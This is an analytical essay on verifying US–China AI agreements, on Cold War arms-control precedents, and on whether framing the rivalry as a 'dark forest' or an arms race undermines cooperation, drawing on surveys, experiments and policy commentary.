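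Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, because weapons move around and armies will not let rivals examine them. Baker (2025) proposes six layers of verification in the RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and also finds that significant research progress is needed before states could rely on the results. These are forecasts about equipment that mostly does not exist, and the five years of work cannot begin until someone funds it.

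### Inspections and secrets

To reassure a rival, an inspection has to be thorough, but a thorough inspection may also show the rival what to copy or attack. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argue that this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, so inspectors have to look closely, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals a great deal.

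Vaynman and Volpe contrast AI with nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can visit a reactor and learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments have tolerated intrusive visits. An inspector who studied a leading AI model might learn how its developer trains models, what data it uses, and where the armed forces depend on the model. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would not work for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

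They assume that checking such a model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data, which the neutral data centre is supposed to avoid. If that scheme worked, their argument would be much weaker. Daley thinks the main engineering task is to make the evidence of compliance separable from everything else, a property he calls "filterability", and to let the inspected country see what the monitors collected and kept. He mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but says it is conjecture whether anyone could do the same for a large data centre against a hostile state.

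Even harmless-looking reports can reveal secrets when a rival collects enough of them. A series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's chips are. Better AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival can store today's reports and analyse them with tomorrow's models. So better monitoring, though meant to end suspicion, could start another regress of suspicion and make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubts. Opponents at home use those doubts to demand stricter checks, and the stricter checks increase the fear of spying.

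Vaynman and Volpe suggest checking something easier, whether an AI system is military or civilian. They want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would keep the two distinguishable, for example by requiring separate hardware or safety protocols. This could work for drones, which other states can watch or capture. It seems less likely to work for a model inside an intelligence agency, since the agency could ignore the requirement and no outsider would notice. Their plan would also leave civilian companies free to race to superintelligence, so it addresses only part of the fear behind the AI rivalry.

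### Two Cold War treaties

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union reconciled inspection with secrecy. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Because the ban was total, even one such missile found after the deadline was a violation, and inspectors did not need to know how many other weapons the country had. They visited listed sites and watched the gates of one missile factory in each country, but had no general right to search elsewhere. Secretary of State George Shultz, whom Harack and colleagues quote, told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty's measures would do the job.

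The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, failed to change Russian policy, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Evidence of a violation gives a government a reason to act, but its response may not bring the other side back into compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963, and Daley's account shows how narrow the gap was. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, and they also disagreed about procedures. More visits would give more assurance but also more opportunities to spy, and neither number followed from the science. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests,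 the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

American opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests also pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible in principle, but the difficulty depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheat would leave. Any limit on AI will attract similar objections, some of them valid. Engineers can advise on how large a hidden training run the verification system must catch, how quickly, and how often it may fail, but someone else will have to decide.

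Governments accept more doubt about compliance when cheating matters less to them. According to Harack and colleagues, states took decades to agree on a chemical weapons treaty because they first wanted to solve verification. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers did not think secret violations would seriously threaten them. If Washington and Beijing believe that AI could decide who dominates the world, they will presumably want at least as much assurance as the chemical treaty gives.

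### Copies and better algorithms

Arms inspectors have usually counted things that are hard to duplicate. Minval Politika's Russian-language version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay notes that governments can track nuclear materials far better than the components of AI, which private companies mostly develop. Anyone with a finished model's weights can copy them onto ordinary storage, and once a company publishes them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, no inspector can account for every copy.

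Rules about how developers create a model would at least apply before anyone had a copy. Harack and colleagues prefer such rules to rules about how people use finished models, mainly because they expect agreements about the sources of power to be more stable than agreements about power itself. They compare this to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, doubts that arms control can be adapted in this way. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error, because the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But governments can count chips and measure electricity, so the objection is stronger against a limit on AI in general than against a rule about very large training runs. A cap would still be unpopular, because the same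 chips serve the rest of the economy.

Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let a developer get the same ability from fewer chips. Suppose that every year researchers halve the computing power needed to train a given model. After three years, a developer could train it with an eighth of the original amount and stay far below a threshold meant to catch it. The two governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more sites, including ordinary businesses, and each would risk exposing more secrets. Daley points out that a model can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power to reason when it answers a question.

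Harack and colleagues tried to allow for this by assuming in their forecast that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can spread training over many data centres with little loss. They propose checking what the computers do as well as how many there are, but this brings back the problem of secrecy. A treaty that relied on chip counts alone would reveal less but go out of date sooner. It might still be worth having for a few years as a source of warning, provided nobody mistook it for a limit on what AI can do.

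### Three levels of cooperation

A few days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, The Economist described three types of cooperation in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). They range from conversation to intrusive checks:

- **Parallel reassurance.** The two governments explain their plans to each other and write their own rules separately.
- **Common test methods.** They agree on how to measure dangerous behaviour in a model, but keep the results to themselves.
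- **Joint tests with verification.** They develop tests together, share the results, and accept inspections or send information about their data centres to an international umpire.

Parallel reassurance is possible now, and the dialogue that began in September is a start. Karson Elmgren of IAPS told The Economist that if both governments read the same technical papers, they may each respond sensibly without coordinating. This requires almost no trust, but it gives neither government a way to detect a broken promise. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is an example of this kind of reassurance. A participant in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says that verifying it would require learning how each military uses AI, which both keep secret.

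The United States and China could probably also agree on common test methods, at least for a few dangers that both governments recognise, such as help with making biological weapons. Chinese and American developers already share some technical standards. According to The Economist, Baidu and other large Chinese laboratories have adopted open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate. Testing is more sensitive because information about a model's safety is hard to separate from information about how to develop it, as Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says in the article. Keeping the results private reduces the risk of revealing how to develop the model.

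If a Chinese company keeps its test results private, Washington cannot know whether the model failed or whether the company ran the test at all. Published models are an exception, because American researchers can download the weights of many Chinese models and run an agreed test themselves. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with most leading American models, though they may be able to query some through paid services. The United States would therefore benefit more at first, and Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return.

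Joint tests with inspections would not work at present levels of trust. The equipment is not ready, and neither government has shown willingness to let the other into its most important data centres. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The Economist, says Chinese strategists are wary of agreements with a technologically superior partner, partly because of the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. The wider climate is also poor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February with no successor.

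The two countries could nevertheless prepare for inspections before they are willing to accept them. Each could keep new AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that a later visit would expose less. Scientists from both countries could test monitoring devices at a site that holds nothing valuable, and invite each other to cheat the devices or extract secrets from them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an expert exchange on verification and recommends doing technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

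The effort to ban nuclear tests provides a precedent for this. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly for anyone to take that long. Ding expects governments to act seriously only after a tragic accident, as they did after the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. If he is right, negotiators may suddenly want monitoring equipment that takes years to build.

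## Does calling the rivalry a dark forest make cooperation less likely?

Governments will pay for monitoring equipment only if their officials think the other side might keep an agreement. Calling the US–China rivalry a dark forest implies that the other side won't. Leaders who accept this may race or strike first because they think the other side has to. The other side may then respond in kind, which would make their belief true even if it was false at first.

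The metaphor can make cooperation less likely only in some circumstances. In the assurance game described earlier, a government should hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. Suppose that both governments are 70 per cent confident, and the metaphor lowers this to 60. Both then race, which confirms each government's suspicion of the other, and neither learns that the other had been willing to hold back. The same ten-point drop would change nothing if both had started at 95 per cent, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race whatever they expect the other to do.

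The metaphor could do more damage by exaggerating the stakes. A government that comes to see falling behind in AI as a kind of extinction will want to be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and few governments have trusted a rival that much.

### Wendt and the realists

The American political scientist Alexander Wendt gave this worry its best-known theoretical form in a 1992 article, *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. Neorealists think anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, forces states to distrust each other. Wendt replied that anarchy alone does not determine whether two states are friends or enemies, because they learn this from how they treat each other. He imagined two parties with no shared history. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and after enough exchanges each has settled expectations of the other. If the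 gestures are threatening, they learn to be enemies.

Wendt considered Liu's case, first contact with aliens, sixteen years before *The Dark Forest*. He thought that people would be very alert, but that whether they attacked would depend on how they interpreted the aliens' first gesture. On his account, a leader who has learned from a novel to interpret every gesture as hostile will provoke the hostility he expects. But Wendt also thought that once states have learned to treat each other as enemies, each has good evidence for continuing, so changing their vocabulary would not be enough to end the distrust.

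Realists answer that overlooking a real threat is worse than fearing an imaginary one. John Mearsheimer, one of the best known, argues that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, which may change after the first state has lowered its guard. In a 2000 review of Wendt's work, Dale Copeland objected that a friendly gesture may be a deception.

Under the assurance game's payoffs, the realists are right if there is only one round. A government that races needlessly gets 3 instead of 4, while one that trusts wrongly gets 0 instead of 2, so misplaced trust is the worse mistake. But suppose there are five rounds, and either mistake leads both governments to race from the second round onwards. The needless racer gets 3 and then four rounds of 2, a total of 11 instead of the 20 it would have got from mutual restraint. The government that trusted wrongly gets 0 and then four rounds of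 2, a total of 8 instead of the 10 it would have got by racing from the start. Needless suspicion now loses 9, while misplaced trust still loses only 2.

The realists' answer is therefore strongest if the first mistake is fatal. In AI, that depends on whether one side's lead could become decisive before the other side could respond. The pessimist is being prudent if that could happen, but otherwise may be starting an unnecessary race.

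### A beast or a virus

The choice of metaphor matters little unless metaphors change what people decide. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. The text described crime to some readers as a wild beast preying on the city, and to others as a virus infecting it. Everyone then suggested what Addison should do.

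Most people favoured enforcement, such as more police, but those who had read about a beast favoured it more often than those who had read about a virus, by a little under 20 percentage points in the first experiment. A similar difference appeared when the texts differed by only one word. The psychologists had also asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it, while those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Readers of the crime story seemed to apply these solutions to crime.

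Few readers thought the metaphor had influenced them. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported four later experiments in which the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four follow-up experiments in which Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version of the text with no metaphor, and in some experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement whichever word the text used. The original design could not have revealed this because it had no neutral version. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies but that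 the metaphors still had some influence.

The effect is probably real in some conditions but easily disappears in others. It also differs from the effect that matters here, because the readers knew nothing about Addison and had no stake in it, whereas a president deciding about China has advisers, intelligence reports and long-held opinions. On the other hand, "dark forest" comes with an argument for striking first, which a single word like "beast" does not. Even a small effect could matter, because a fairly small change in confidence can tip the largest group of leaders into racing and cause restraint to break down.

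### Experiments about an AI race

No published experiment seems to have tested the dark forest metaphor itself. A few have tested messages about an AI race between the United States and China, and their results don't fit well with the worry that such language makes cooperation less likely.

The most careful is a survey experiment on American adults, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes. GovAI is a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. Everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read a short article, of which there were three versions:

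- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the Musk version had much effect. It led to a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The nationalist and Hawking versions changed little. The Hawking version contained the same warning about war as the Musk version, so it is hard to say which part of the Musk version had the effect.

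The experiment is somewhat reassuring, since frightening people about a race made them less willing to join it. But all the participants had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of that phrase. The nationalist article may have had no effect because the opening sentence had already influenced participants in the same way.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a much smaller experiment, with 42 people recruited from a channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them imagined being the US president in a situation close to the dark forest: China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was hiding its intentions, and every adviser recommended an immediate military strike. Thirty-eight per cent of this group, or about eight people, authorised the strike.

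Participants also estimated the chances of several forms of US–China cooperation over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates than the other group. They put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28 per cent, compared with 23, and of a robust joint pause at 19 per cent, compared with 13. The combined difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.040), and because the sample was small and came from one online community, it could easily disappear in a larger study. If the difference is real, the same story can lead people to expect more cooperation in general even though many of them would still strike in the crisis itself.

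Opinion polls suggest that the idea of a race has not made American voters hostile to restraint. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, the public seems to agree with the White House that winning the race should be a top priority. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats call it important for the country to lead. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey would choose stricter rules even if that might give China the lead.

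An older poll by America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, suggests the opposite. The group asked the same people about AI policy twice, with a question in between about the prospect of China leading in AI. The second time, a third preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as fast as possible, more than the first time. But the group mentions no comparison group, so the question in between may simply have prompted the answer.

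### Who promotes the race, and why

The metaphor's effect on officials and companies matters more than its effect on voters, who don't negotiate with Beijing. Officials and companies are hard to study with experiments, but several researchers have traced how talk of an AI race spread among them. Their work is the closest available evidence about the dark forest metaphor, which is still much less common in Washington than talk of a race.

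In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that the two countries compete over AI, but he thinks the goal the story attributes to China is fictional, and he warns that people who believe the story may create the race it describes.

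Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes how American companies used the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In a later submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to relax copyright rules.

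*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies invoke national security to argue against domestic regulation. It finds similar arguments in both countries, though the American ones are more explicit.

The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false, so Transformer also looks at what China has done. China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. This is good evidence about policy so far, but weaker evidence of what China would do if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near. The article and the research behind it also count as one piece of evidence, because the article's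 writer is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

The most direct sign of harm to cooperation comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The White House had just published an AI plan, declaring a race for global dominance in its first line. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, heard a Chinese participant say that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington the following year, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules. In both countries, opponents of cooperation could use talk of a race to make its supporters look naive or disloyal. These are two incidents, and nobody has measured how common such incidents are.

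*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews 62 academic publications on a related phrase, "AI Cold War", and finds that both countries contribute to the narrative. American companies and security agencies describe AI as a matter of national security to win money or avoid rules, while China's central government does so to mobilise local officials, businesses and the public. Each country can then quote the other's rhetoric. Beijing probably helps to spread the phrase when it complains about a "cold war mentality".

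He and Heeks also recall that American officials in the Cold War based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, both of which turned out to be fictional. A government can therefore arm against an imaginary lead. But the officials lacked facts about Soviet factories, so the episode doesn't show that better language would have prevented the mistake.

### Does the rhetoric follow the competition?

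Others think this research has cause and effect backwards. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races already under way and barely controlled, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. If he is right, people talk about a race because there is one, and they would behave much the same way if they called it something else.

The order of events gives this view some support. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh earlier saw more truth in the rhetoric. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage people to neglect safety, but added that such talk "also reflects real shifts in strategy". The two positions are compatible if the competition for talent, markets and military advantage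 is real and only the race to superintelligence is invented.

American officials have used the language of a race to justify both restricting chip sales and allowing them, which suggests that the language does not determine the policy. The Biden administration feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good, so it restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Trump administration also spoke of a race but redefined victory as getting the world to use American technology, and it allowed some chip sales that its predecessor's logic would have ruled out. Officials seem to have chosen their policies for other reasons and then described them as the way to win.

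But both administrations assumed that America had to win *something*. The word "race" left them free to choose how to compete but made it harder to propose a slowdown on equal terms. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Rhetoric probably matters in this limited way, by discrediting some options before anyone examines them. "Dark forest" would discredit more options than "race" does, because Luo Ji's hunters, unlike runners, cannot agree to stop.

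### Compared with a race, a cold war and a trap

People who give up the dark forest metaphor will probably use another one, so its faults matter only in comparison with theirs.

| Metaphor | Source of danger | Can two peaceful countries end in conflict? | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Each side's efforts to get ahead | Yes, but the phrase does not explain how | Go faster, or agree limits |
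| Cold war | Hostile systems and rival blocs | Mainly by accident | Contain the rival and recruit allies |
| Thucydides trap | A rising power frightens the ruling one | Yes, if the balance of power shifts | Slow the rise, or make room for it |
| Dark forest | Neither side can know what the other intends | Yes, through fear alone | Hide, and strike first |

The last row has the worst advice of the four but arguably the best explanation, because it includes the chain of suspicion. Suppose American satellites show China moving data centres underground. An official who thinks in terms of a race will probably conclude that China is preparing to speed up its AI development. One who thinks in terms of the chain of suspicion will also ask whether China expects an attack because it believes Washington thinks China is close to superintelligence. If so, it might help for Washington to say credibly that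 it doesn't think this, but an official who never asks what China believes about American beliefs has no reason to say so.

The Thucydides trap comes closer, since fear is part of it. (He and Heeks cite scholars who dispute how Graham Allison chose the historical cases behind it.) But the ruling power may be afraid because it has correctly judged the rising power's growth, in which case better information would not calm it. The remedy would have to be a change in the balance of power or in what each country is willing to accept.

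The chain of suspicion, by contrast, can trap two governments that both want peace and would both stop if each knew the other wanted it too. This idea is the hardest to express in the other three vocabularies. Because a race has competitors who want to win and a cold war has enemies, people who use those terms tend to blame a failure to cooperate on somebody's ambition, and then to look for the culprit in the other capital. People who blame missing information instead have reason to look for ways to supply it. Jersey Lee's account of two governments that understand and distrust each other suggests that this diagnosis will sometimes be wrong, but officials can at least check it.

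Most people who borrow from Liu don't use this part of his argument. The Zhihu users Zhang describes were certain that America was hostile, so they didn't need a regress of doubts. Liu's two phrases can also be used separately. "Chain of suspicion" describes the problem without specifying a response, while "dark forest" adds the armed hunters. People who remember only the hunters learn how to respond to a stranger, but not why the stranger might be just as frightened as they are.
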